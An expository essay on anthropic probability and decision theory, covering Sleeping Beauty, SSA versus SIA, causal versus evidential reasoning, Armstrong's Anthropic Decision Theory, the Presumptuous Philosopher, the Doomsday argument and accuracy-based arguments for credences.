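If the ten people agree on a plan beforehand, always saying yea is worth \$550 on average and always saying nay is worth \$700, so they should agree on nay. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. You had a 90% chance of becoming one after Tails and a 10% chance after Heads, so your credence in Tails rises to 90%. Saying yea now seems to be worth $0.9\cdot 1000 + 0.1\cdot 100 = 910$ dollars, which is more than the \$700 for nay.

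The 90% is hard to dispute. One contributor imagines an outsider who opens one door, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then chooses for the whole group. If she finds a decider, she should say yea, which is worth \$910. If she finds a non-decider, yea is worth only \$190 and she should say nay. This policy averages \$805. The ten people can't follow it, because those who learn that they aren't deciders don't get to choose.

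This is the same double counting as in the calculator bet, because the number of deciders affects both your credence in Tails and the result you attribute to your choice. An evidential agent who uses SSA with the minimal class avoids this. There is at least one decider whichever way the coin lands, so her credence stays at 1/2, and she compares \$550 for yea with \$700 for nay. If she puts all ten people in her reference class, her credence rises to 90% and she says yea.

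A causal agent with a credence of 90% could say either yea or nay. If she expects any other deciders to say yea, yea is worth \$910 to her and nay only \$70, because her nay would cause a disagreement after Tails. If she expects them to say nay, nay is worth \$700 and yea \$10. Both policies are stable, as in Three Awakenings, though saying nay is better for the charity.

If she divides responsibility, she gets the right answer without knowing what the others expect of each other:

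$$\text{yea: } 0.9\cdot\frac{1000}{9} + 0.1\cdot 100 = 110, \qquad \text{nay: } 0.9\cdot\frac{700}{9} + 0.1\cdot 700 = 140 .$$

These figures are a fifth of \$550 and \$700, because the expected number of deciders is five. One contributor to the discussion thought the calculation looked wrong. Another replied that it would make sense if the organiser instead split the money among the deciders and each counted only the share she donates herself.

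A further change of rule gives a causal agent a reason to divide. Suppose the organiser picks one decider at random and follows only her answer. After Tails, your answer then counts with probability 1/9. With a credence of 90% in Tails, saying yea instead of nay changes the expected donation by

$$0.9\cdot\tfrac19\cdot 300 - 0.1\cdot 600 = -30$$

dollars, whatever the other deciders say. You should say nay. Each answer now makes its own contribution to the expected donation, so the causal thirder and the evidential halfer agree again. The group policies are still worth \$550 and \$700. Only the effect of a single answer has changed.

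### Anthropic Decision Theory

In the 2012 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong complains that work on such problems puts too much weight on anthropic probabilities and neglects whether an agent's copies see themselves as acting together. His *Anthropic Decision Theory* (ADT) therefore uses neither SSA nor SIA. An agent identifies all the decisions linked with her own, then chooses as if she controlled them all, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. When the copies share a goal, this is the same calculation that the evidential halfer makes with the minimal reference class. But an agent using ADT doesn't have to choose a reference class separately, because the linked decisions determine whom she counts.

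Armstrong supports the theory with three principles:

1. *Anthropic diachronic consistency*: an earlier self with the same preferences wouldn't pay to change what her later self decides in a given state of information.
2. *Irrelevant outside details*: if everyone who makes the decision faces the same situation, it doesn't matter whether there was also an earlier Beauty who could have planned it.
3. *Irrelevant inside details*: if two problems have the same worlds, probabilities and possible linked decisions, and each decision has the same value for the agents, they should decide alike in both.

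Consistency determines what Beauty should do about the coupon if she exists on Sunday and keeps the same goal throughout. Assuming that outside details are irrelevant extends the answer to the incubator, where nobody exists beforehand. For selfish agents, we need to assume that inside details are irrelevant, because an outsider can't adopt the goal of "my own money" for two people at once.

The theory gives these limits for the coupon:

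| What the agent cares about | Highest price | Odds resemble |
|---|---|---|
| An impersonal goal | 67p | SIA |
| The total welfare of her copies | 67p | SIA |
| The average welfare of her copies | 50p | SSA |
| Her own welfare, in the psychological sense | 50p | SSA |
| Her own welfare, in the physical sense | 67p | SIA |

Armstrong gives an example in which one person has reason to average over her own wakings. Beauty spends her winnings on chocolate, which she eats at once, and a week after the experiment she wakes for good. Because of the drug, she remembers only one of her wakings after Tails. If she values remembered pleasure, two lots of chocolate are worth no more to her than one, so she will pay no more than 50p.

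If everyone buys, each person loses $c$ after Heads and gains $1-c$ after Tails. The average changes by the same amounts, so by the third principle, a selfish agent should pay no more than 50p, just like an agent who values the average.

But who is the agent that she cares about? In the psychological sense, anyone with her memories and character counts as her, so she exists whichever way the coin lands and the calculation above applies. In the physical sense she is one particular body, which the machine might never have made. Suppose there are two possible bodies. The machine makes both after Tails and picks one at random after Heads. The value of buying to the owner of a given body, judged before the toss, is

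$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-c) + \tfrac12(1-c) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34 c ,$$

which is positive up to 67p. She counts Heads for less because half the time she isn't there to lose anything.

### When are decisions linked?

Two decisions can match without being linked. Armstrong observes that Beauty and a stranger would each pick up a twenty-pound note in the street, but the stranger would do so even if Beauty didn't. He defines two agents' decisions as linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, *even after taking into account that they know this*. The last condition excludes cases where one agent reasons "she thinks as I do, so she will do what I do" but the other doesn't reason that way about the first, because acting on that reasoning would make the first agent different from the other.

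The 2011 version gives a test for agents who aren't exact copies. Each agent works out what both would do if both assumed that they were linked. If the results match, they may assume the link, because doing so makes it true. Armstrong's published paper calls this a *self-confirming linking*.

His example has two types of Beauty with the same selfless goal, one of whom dislikes trading and suffers a penalty worth 5p if she buys. There is one of each after Tails, and after Heads the single person is equally likely to be either. If they assume that they are linked, they expect:

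| Price | Type without the penalty | Type with the penalty | Is the linking self-confirming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | gains 10p, buys | gains 5p, buys | yes |
| 66p | gains 1p, buys | loses 4p, refuses | no |
| 70p | loses 5p, refuses | loses 10p, refuses | yes |

At 66p they can't treat their decisions as linked, and Armstrong says that both then refuse. He also says that without the linking both would refuse at 60p, expecting losses of 10p and 15p. These figures are correct only if each of them gives Tails a credence of 1/2 after learning which type she is. She would do so under SSA if the reference class includes both types. Under SIA she would give Tails 2/3, since her type is certain to exist after Tails but has only an even chance of existing after Heads. A causal thirder of either type would therefore buy at 60p without considering linkings. So an ADT agent's decision when a linking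 fails still depends on the kind of probability that the theory was meant to avoid.

More than one linking can be self-confirming. Deciding as separate causal agents is one, but Armstrong notes that another is often better for everyone. If the agents disagree about which linking is best, they face a bargaining problem, which he leaves aside.

### Objections about selfish agents

A selfish thirder can reject Armstrong's argument for 50p. She grants that a selfish agent and one who values the average face the same table of outcomes. But she thinks she is twice as likely to be in the Tails world as in the Heads world, and that this matters a great deal to someone who wants money for herself. Under the third principle, this difference in probability is irrelevant. In Beauty's case, a thirder and a halfer can both check the price of 67p by asking what Beauty wanted on Sunday. The selfish agent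 in the incubator has no earlier self whose wishes could settle the question, so the answer depends on whether one accepts the principle.

Long-run results seem to support the thirder. If a thousand incubators run and everyone buys at 60p, the roughly fifteen hundred people created gain an average of 6.7p each, the same as Beauty's gain per waking. If they all follow the supposedly correct selfish policy and refuse, they gain nothing. Armstrong answers that long-run counts can't decide the matter, because guessing Tails is right two thirds of the time if we score every copy's guess but only half the time if we score each experiment once. A selfish person, however, seems to have no reason to score experiments instead of people.

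A better reply uses Bostrom's point that many runs in one world are a different problem from a single run. An agent who averages over all her copies in a thousand runs counts all fifteen hundred people and should buy at 60p. With two runs, the most she should pay is 7/12 of a pound, or about 58p, and with one run it is 50p. This removes the inconsistency, but it makes the amount a selfish woman should pay for her own coupon depend on how many other incubators are running, even if she will never meet anyone they create.

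The physical sense of selfishness avoids that result, since the limit is 67p however many machines there are. But it faces a problem that a contributor to the forum discussion *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* raises for updateless choice in general. In the coupon case, the agent can leave out the worlds where she doesn't exist because her choice changes nothing for her there. If her choice helps determine whether she exists, however, she has to put a value on not existing. It is odd for her decision to depend on that value, since no rule for updating credences requires it.

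Other critics say that ADT still relies on anthropic probabilities when the agents are selfish. To value a policy, a selfish agent must decide how much weight to give to being each of the people it affects. Someone who identifies with her psychology pays 50p and someone who identifies with her body pays 67p, which are the prices that a selfish halfer and a selfish thirder would pay. The disagreement about credences has become a disagreement about personal identity, which may be no easier to resolve.

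### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In this thought experiment, physicists have two theories they consider equally likely, one in which the universe contains a trillion observers and another in which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to find out which is true, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory almost certain.

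Armstrong takes the simplest case, with one such philosopher in the small universe and $K$ of them in the large one, where $K$ is a trillion trillion. Suppose each is offered a bet that wins £1 if the universe is large. The largest loss that he will risk depends on his pairing and his values:

| Pairing | Values the total | Values the average | Values only his own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | £$K$ | £1 | £$K$ |
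| EDT with SSA | £$K$ | £1 | £1 |
| CDT with SSA | £1 | £$1/K$ | £1 |
| EDT with SIA | £$K^2$ | £$K$ | £$K$ |

This case works like the coupon case, but with many more copies. The average here is over the philosophers only, and the table assumes that every extra pound is worth the same. Even if the physicists' experiment favoured the small universe by a million to one, a causal thirder who valued the total would still risk a million trillion pounds to win one pound, and so would an evidential halfer.

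Armstrong thinks that readers find the philosopher absurd because they imagine him as selfish. On ADT, a philosopher who is selfish in the psychological sense bets at even odds. He knows that if the universe is large, a vast number of philosophers are betting with him, but he doesn't care about their winnings. A philosopher who values the total accepts the enormous odds. Armstrong doesn't find this paradoxical, because $K$ people win if the universe is large, and the bet is no stranger than any other in which an agent accepts a likely loss for a chance at a huge gain. He suggests that people have different intuitions about Beauty because they tend to imagine her as selfless.

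A philosopher who is selfish in the physical sense would still accept the enormous odds, so selfishness alone doesn't remove the paradox. The story was also originally about the philosopher's confidence, not his bets. An evidential halfer who values the total can make the same bets without that confidence, since she still gives each theory a credence of 1/2.

The number of philosophers matters. If each universe contains exactly one, then $N_w = 1$ in both and SIA favours neither theory. As Armstrong explains, the philosopher is $K$ times more likely to exist in the large universe, but anyone there is $K$ times less likely to be the philosopher. SSA with all observers in the reference class, however, favours the *small* universe by $K$ to one. An evidential agent with these credences would make bets as extreme as the original philosopher's, but on the opposite theory. This doesn't happen when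 the large universe contains $K$ philosophers, because philosophers then make up the same fraction of all observers in both universes.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, which Armstrong traces to a 1983 paper by Brandon Carter and W. H. McCrea, applies this kind of reasoning to human history. Suppose the ordinary evidence makes it equally likely that there will be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. You know roughly how many people were born before you, and both histories contain someone in your position. If your reference class is all humans, SSA divides each history's weight by its population. The history with 200 billion humans then has a probability of 1,000/1,001, so humanity will probably die out fairly soon.

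SIA gives each history a probability of 1/2, because you have one copy in each. SSA does the same with the minimal reference class. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer who uses that class will therefore both bet on human survival at even odds. An evidential halfer whose reference class is all humans will instead risk up to £1,000 to win £1 on humanity ending early. She is the only decider in either history, but her reference class is a thousand times larger in one than in the other, so the condition for agreement fails.

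Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two coupons. An event $X$ has probability $p$ and ensures that humanity survives. If it happens, there will be $\Omega$ humans in total, and if not, there will be only $\omega$. An unrelated event $Y$ also has probability $p$. You can have a coupon that pays you £1 if $X$ happens or one that pays you £1 if $Y$ happens. If you value the average welfare of all humans, a pound is worth more in a smaller population, so the coupons are worth

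$$\text{for } X: \; \frac{p}{\Omega}, \qquad \text{for } Y: \; p\left(\frac{p}{\Omega} + \frac{1-p}{\omega}\right).$$

You prefer the coupon on $Y$. With $p = 1/2$ and the populations above, it is worth about 500 times as much to you as the other coupon. Someone who values the total is indifferent between the two.

You used the ordinary probability of survival, but an observer might conclude from your choice of coupon that you think humanity is doomed. A selfish agent who accepted the Doomsday argument would compare the same two expressions, apart from a constant factor, and so would choose the same coupon. Her factors of $1/\Omega$ and $1/\omega$ would come from SSA, while yours come from averaging.

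The 2011 version applies ADT to a selfish Adam and Eve, from another of Bostrom's thought experiments. They have an even chance of conceiving, and if they do, they will have a trillion trillion descendants. One coupon pays them £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 if they do. Since they know who they are, they value each coupon at 50p, so they don't bet as if having no descendants were more likely.

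Armstrong then supposes that every human begins life able to reason but not knowing which human she is. If there are no descendants, she is certainly Adam or Eve. If there are, her chance of being one of them is about two in a trillion trillion, so the coupon on having no descendants seems about half a trillion trillion times as valuable as the other. If she can bind herself at this stage, she will commit to taking it if she turns out to be Adam or Eve. If she can't, she will value the coupons equally once she learns who she is. So on ADT, a selfish person bets like a believer in the Doomsday argument only if she is bound by a choice she made, or would have made, before she knew her place in history.

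Armstrong concludes that the agent prefers the coupon on $Y$ because she values the average, and that her preference is no reason to expect extinction. He explains the bet without using the Doomsday argument's credences, but he doesn't show that those credences are wrong. Someone who accepts SSA with all humans as the reference class will still expect humanity to end early, whatever she thinks about average welfare.

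## Can SSA and SIA still be compared?

Beauty can bet well as a thirder who follows CDT or as a halfer who follows EDT, so we can't work out from good betting alone how confident she should be that the coin landed Heads.

### Letting the decision theory decide

Briggs accepts this result and concludes that the right credence depends on the right decision theory. This lets a view about how to choose affect a belief about a coin, which sounds odd. Briggs admits that it mixes practical rationality with the rationality of beliefs, but replies that nearly every argument for having probabilistic beliefs does the same. Dutch book arguments assume that an agent shouldn't expose herself to a foreseeable loss, and other arguments derive her credences from rules about her preferences.

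This reply is weaker than it looks. When an agent has one copy in every world, causal and evidential decision theorists normally accept the same bets, so she can use a Dutch book to check her credences without first deciding which theory is right. But in Beauty's case, the assumptions about how to make decisions also determine which credence she ends up with.

Suppose that Beauty thinks CDT and EDT are equally likely to be right. Briggs advises her to give Tails a credence of 2/3 if CDT is right and 1/2 if EDT is right, so she might compromise on 7/12. With that credence, she will pay up to 58p for the coupon if she follows CDT and up to 74p if she follows EDT. The best limit is 67p, so the compromise gives her the wrong limit on either theory. She does better if she settles on a decision theory first and picks her credence to suit it, but then a persuasive article about Newcomb's problem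 could change her credence about how the coin landed. DiGiovanni finds this kind of dependence bizarre.

Briggs's advice to evidential theorists also has exceptions. An evidential halfer still loses money in Conitzer's white and black rooms if she treats her choice in one room as evidence of her choice in the other.

### Doing without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong responds with Anthropic Decision Theory, which sets Beauty's price for the coupon without assigning her a credence in Tails on waking.

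That is enough if she only wants to know what to do. But she may wonder how the coin landed even when she has nothing at stake. We could define her credence as the odds at which she bets, but then it would depend on her values. A Beauty who values the total winnings of her copies would be 2/3 confident of Tails, while one who values the average would be 1/2 confident, even though they have the same evidence.

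Armstrong could answer that the question is incomplete until we say whether to average over runs or over wakings. When Beauty always buys the coupon at 60p, the evidential halfer forecasts that the current run will earn 10p, and the causal thirder forecasts 33p. The average is 10p if we count each run's total once. It is 33p if we count that total at every waking, because we then count the profitable runs twice. Each forecast is correct for one way of counting, and perhaps there is nothing more to know.

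This is fairly convincing for Beauty, who knows everything about the experiment except the result of the toss and the day. It is less convincing for the physicists in Bostrom's story, who want to know how large the universe is. In a universe so big that every possible instrument reading is seen by somebody, they need a rule for what to infer from their own reading. They can use Anthropic Decision Theory to decide how to bet after a reading, but they want to know which cosmological theory is true.

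### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Perhaps we should judge Beauty's credences by how close they come to the truth. Kierland and Monton suggested this in 2005, and Briggs develops their proposal using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a credence in a proposition and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. If Beauty's credence in Heads is $x$, she scores $(1-x)^2$ at a waking after Heads and $x^2$ at a waking after Tails.

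After Tails she has the same credence twice, and we can either add the two scores or average them. The expected scores are

$$T(x) = \tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2x^2, \qquad A(x) = \tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2 .$$

The total $T$ has slope $3x - 1$, so $T$ is lowest at $x = 1/3$. The average $A$ has slope $2x - 1$, so $A$ is lowest at $x = 1/2$.

| Credence in Heads | Expected total inaccuracy | Expected average inaccuracy |
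|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

If Tails leads to $N$ wakings, the best credence is $1/(N+1)$ for the total and still 1/2 for the average.

For Briggs, whether Beauty should minimise her total or her average inaccuracy again depends on the decision theory. Being accurate at one waking doesn't cause her to be accurate at another, so a causal theorist should give every waking the same weight and minimise the total. Averaging would reward her for having too little credence in worlds with many wakings. An evidential theorist takes her accuracy now as proof that she is equally accurate at her other wakings. Adding up the scores would then reward her for having too much credence in those worlds, so she should minimise the average.

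But each half of this argument is circular, because its premise is true only if the credence it supports is correct. Averaging gives Tails a credence of 1/2, which is too low only if 2/3 is correct, and adding gives it 2/3, which is too high only if 1/2 is correct.

There is also a general reason why the two measures favour these credences. Let $s_w$ be Beauty's score at each waking in world $w$. The expected total is $\sum_w P(w)N_w s_w$, which is a constant times the score a thirder expects at her present waking. The expected average is $\sum_w P(w)s_w$, which is the score a halfer expects. The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that anyone who calculates her expected score from her own credences will find that those credences do best. So the total must favour the thirder's credences and the average must favour the halfer's. The same is true of any other proper score, so switching to one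 wouldn't help.

An evidential theorist could also reject Briggs's choice of measure. When Beauty bets, she cares about the total money from all her wakings, so she might also care about the total accuracy of her beliefs across them. If she is a halfer, she will calculate that a credence of 1/3 in Heads has a better expected score than her own 1/2. If she is a thirder, she will count the Tails wakings twice, as she does with money, and find that 1/5 has a better expected score than her own 1/3.

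### Adding irrelevant details

Briggs has another argument for being a thirder, which doesn't depend on a decision theory or a score. A good rule for updating should be *stable*, meaning that the credences it produces shouldn't change when we add irrelevant details to the description of an agent's evidence. Ordinary updating is stable. If Linda learns that a coin is fair from a man with a pleasant baritone voice, her credence in Heads should be 1/2 whether or not we mention his voice.

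The *Halfer Rule*, which is SSA with the minimal reference class, isn't stable. As we saw with Technicolor Beauty, a piece of coloured paper can lower a double halfer's credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Beauty can produce almost the same effect herself by tossing a coin ten times whenever she wakes and noting the sequence, an idea Briggs credits to Robert Stalnaker. Any particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 1,024 at each waking, so it is almost twice as likely to turn up during the experiment if she wakes twice. Whatever sequence she gets, the Halfer Rule then gives Heads a credence of about 0.3334.

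This works for any detail that is rare and equally likely at every waking. The chance that it occurs somewhere in a world is roughly proportional to the number of wakings there, $N_w$. When a double halfer notices the detail, she therefore multiplies each world's weight by about $N_w$, as a thirder did from the start. Each world then has only one waking she could be in, so the thirder makes no further adjustment and the two agree. The thirder's credence in Heads doesn't change when she notices the detail.

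Real wakings differ in many small ways, such as the sound of the rain or an itch. A double halfer who takes all her evidence into account would therefore almost always assign Heads a probability of about 1/3. Her answer of 1/2 applies only to an idealised Beauty whose wakings are exactly alike.

She could reply that the details are relevant, because she has learnt that at least one waking includes this sequence, and that is more likely after Tails. But she knew before she tossed the coin that every possible sequence would lower her credence in Heads to the same number, so it is hard to see why she needed to toss it.

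As with the coloured paper, halfers can keep the credence at 1/2 by including every waking in the reference class, but that exposes them to Draper and Pust's Dutch book.

Briggs thinks that evidential theorists should be halfers, so the instability of the Halfer Rule should count against EDT. Briggs writes at the start of the chapter that the instability favours EDT over CDT, but writes the opposite in the conclusion. Only the conclusion fits the argument. Briggs considers the instability a possibly weak reason to prefer CDT, because cases with indistinguishable wakings are rare.

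### Sleeping through Tails

Conitzer's case with two coins, one shown to Beauty on each day, is a sharper version of the same objection. Whichever result she sees, a double halfer's credence that the coins match drops from 1/2 to 1/3. This violates the Reflection Principle, and Conitzer points out that one of the main reasons for being a halfer was to respect that principle.

He then asks what else a halfer could believe. Suppose the researchers let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails. If she wakes, the coins can't both have landed Tails. The other three results were equally likely. Giving two Heads extra weight because it leads to two wakings would be a thirder's reasoning, so every halfer should now give each of the three a probability of 1/3.

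The cheaper experiment differs from the original only in what happens on days when the coin shows Tails. Beauty is looking at Heads, so it is unclear why this difference should matter to her. A halfer who says it doesn't matter is left with a credence of 1/3 in the original case too. A halfer who says it does can use the wide reference class, which gives 1/2 in the original and 1/3 in the cheaper version.

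| Credence that the coins match, after seeing Heads | Awake on both days | Asleep on Tails days |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, minimal class | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SSA, all wakings | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Conitzer thinks the wide class gives a sensible generalisation of the halfer's view but causes problems elsewhere. John Pittard describes an experiment in which two participants who reason this way end up with different credences, even though they have the same information and can talk freely. A third person could then make money by trading with both of them. Pittard accepts the disagreement as reasonable because each participant has her own perspective. Conitzer is less comfortable with it, since an outsider could settle their bets without taking either perspective.

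Conitzer calls his example "devastating" for the Halfer Rule, and I see no good way for a double halfer to explain the drop to 1/3. The example is a weaker objection to SSA in general. Someone who uses the wide class can accept that her credences depend on which other wakings exist, because under SSA she already compares herself with them.

### A lucid dream

In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) gives an argument for 1/3 meant to leave halfers of either kind with no reply. He imagines a Lucid Beauty who takes part in the usual experiment but also has the same lucid dream on both mornings. In the dream, she knows she is dreaming, remembers the rules of the experiment, and can reason as well as when she is awake. In the afternoon, the researchers wake her if it is Monday or if the coin landed Tails.

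While she is dreaming, Monday and Tuesday seem equally likely, and so do Heads and Tails. Neither the day nor the coin is evidence about the other, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. If the researchers then wake her, she can rule out the combination of Tuesday and Heads. The remaining three are still equally likely, so her credence in Heads falls to 1/3.

Ackermans then argues that ordinary Beauty should believe the same. The only extra thing Lucid Beauty knows is that she dreams on both mornings, and this doesn't seem to be evidence about the coin. Elga and Lewis never say whether Beauty dreams, so if dreams made a difference, their question would have no definite answer.

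Lucid Beauty didn't know beforehand that the researchers would wake her *today*, so she learns something when she wakes, even though she knew that she would wake at least once. Halfers often cite that knowledge to argue that Beauty learns nothing. Another objection is that nobody can update in the usual way on beliefs about the present time. If you believed at noon that it was noon, you can't get your new credences by conditioning your old ones on its being five past. Ackermans agrees, but replies that "today" refers to the same day in the morning as in the afternoon. Lucid Beauty can therefore consider whether the researchers will wake her today, and later learn that they have.

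The argument is a problem for double halfers. With the minimal reference class, Lucid Beauty gives Heads 1/2 both in her dream and after the researchers wake her. Yet in the dream she was certain they would wake her if the coin had landed Tails, and only half confident they would if it had landed Heads. Being woken is therefore ordinary evidence for Tails, received within a single day, and she has to ignore it to keep her credence at 1/2.

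Lewis accepted ordinary updating, so for Lucid Beauty to give Heads 1/2 after waking, he would have to change the credences she has in the dream. She would have to either be certain that it was Monday or give Heads 2/3 before she had any evidence for it. Ackermans finds both options implausible.

But someone who uses SSA with a wide reference class can accept 1/3 for Lucid Beauty and reject the comparison with ordinary Beauty. The dreams ensure that there is an observer on Tuesday even after Heads. If the reference class contains one member for each day on which Beauty is conscious, it has two members in both worlds. The researchers wake one of them after Heads and both of them after Tails, so SSA gives Heads 1/3. Without the dreams, the class has only one member after Heads and SSA gives 1/2. (If she counts each dream and each waking as a separate member, Lucid Beauty's credence in Heads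 is 2/5, which is another reminder of how much depends on the reference class.)

With this reply, the halfer has to say that a dream on Tuesday would affect what Beauty should believe about the coin on Monday. Ackermans is right that few people would have expected that. But the dreams also remove the difference in the number of observers between heads and tails, which is what SSA and SIA disagree about. The two assumptions then agree if Beauty counts observers by the day.

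The same thing happens when Ackermans defends thirders against one of Bostrom's examples. In Bostrom's version, Beauty wakes only on Monday, but after Tails the researchers also create a million duplicates of her and wake them on later days. A thirder who wakes without knowing whether she is the original gives Heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002. To make this seem less strange, Ackermans supposes that the researchers create all the duplicates on Sunday, let them dream, and wake them only after Tails. This makes the thirder's answer seem natural, because a dreamer is probably a duplicate and a duplicate wakes only after Tails. But the duplicates now exist whichever way the coin lands, so the change doesn't help anyone who found Bostrom's version troubling because the duplicates might never exist.

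### A Beauty who cares only about now

We could also look for bets on which CDT and EDT can't disagree. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer suggests making Beauty *myopic*. She discounts both the past and everything after the next few minutes extremely heavily, though she isn't irrational. The researchers pay her in chocolate as soon as she has chosen.

Such preferences make sense even when Beauty has nothing to decide. If she knows that she wakes on both days but gets chocolate only on Tuesday, she will hope that today is Tuesday. Conitzer compares her to a man in an example by Caspar Hare. The man has forgotten his name after a train crash, and when he hears that a victim called A needs painful surgery, he hopes that he is the other victim, B.

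Suppose the myopic Beauty can trade part of a chocolate bar for a coupon that she can immediately redeem for a whole bar if the coin landed Tails. She knows that she makes the same choice at any other waking, but she doesn't care about the chocolate she gets there. Causal and evidential agents will therefore trade the same amount, up to half a bar if they are halfers and up to two thirds if they are thirders. We can now infer Beauty's credence in Tails from the most she will trade, as we could with the selfish agents in the incubator.

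But we still don't know which price is right. Before, we could ask what Beauty would have wanted on Sunday, but if she is myopic then too, she doesn't care how much chocolate she gets on Monday. Long-run results don't help either. At a price of 0.6 bars, buyers gain an average of 0.07 bars per waking, but they lose 0.1 bars if we average within each run first and then across runs. We have to choose between counting wakings and counting runs, just as we had to choose between total and average accuracy.

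Conitzer doubts that his own proposal can settle much. If we allow Beauty a wider range of preferences and games, her choices may depend on things other than her credences, but if we restrict the range this severely, we may learn no more than we could by simply asking what she should believe. He thinks the best hope may be to look for cases between these extremes and collect small pieces of evidence, none of them convincing alone.

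### From decision theory to credences, and back

If an argument about Newcomb's problem has convinced you of CDT, you should become a thirder only if you also accept that your credences should lead you to the choices with the best ex ante value. A causal theorist has some reason to doubt this requirement, because she already accepts that rational people predictably end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz uses this point to defend the causal halfer in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*.

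Yamada makes this point against causal thirders. When the bookie offers Beauty a bet on Heads at every waking, the fair odds are 2 to 1. A thirder who adds up the week's winnings and losses will demand 4 to 1, so she needs CDT to get 2 to 1. But the long-run and Dutch book arguments for 2 to 1 also rely on adding up the results of several bets that don't cause one another. Yamada argues that a thirder who ignores such results when she chooses can't use them to support the odds.

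I think she can recover part of the argument. On Sunday, choosing a plan for the week would cause all the bets in it, so even a causal theorist should care about their total. She can say it would be better not to change her mind on waking. But this relies on a separate principle about sticking to plans, which CDT doesn't provide and Schwarz rejects.

An evidential theorist needs the same principle to conclude that she should be a halfer. DiGiovanni follows EDT but rejects the principle and keeps his anthropic updating. An evidential theorist who accepts the principle can also satisfy it by choosing updatelessly, and then her choices give her no reason to prefer SSA to SIA.

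A view about SSA and SIA can also support a decision theory, as when Briggs treats the instability of the Halfer Rule as a reason to prefer CDT. For example, suppose you are 50% confident in CDT and 80% confident in SIA, EDT and SSA are the only alternatives, and you treat the two questions as independent. If you then become certain of the ex ante principle, and take it to rule out CDT with SSA and EDT with SIA, the remaining pairings have weights of $0.5\cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ for CDT with SIA and $0.5\cdot 0.2 = 0.1$ for EDT with SSA. Your confidence in CDT rises to $0.4/0.5 = 80\%$.

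If you were only 50% confident in the principle and then noticed that it rules out the other two pairings, your confidence in CDT would rise to just 60%. Your confidence in the principle would fall to about 33%, because the pairings it rules out together had half of your confidence.

Reasons to favour SSA would work in the same way. Someone who rejects SIA because of the Presumptuous Philosopher, and who accepts the ex ante principle, has a reason to prefer EDT and therefore to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It would be strange to base that choice on a view about the size of the universe, and she might reasonably doubt the principle for that reason.
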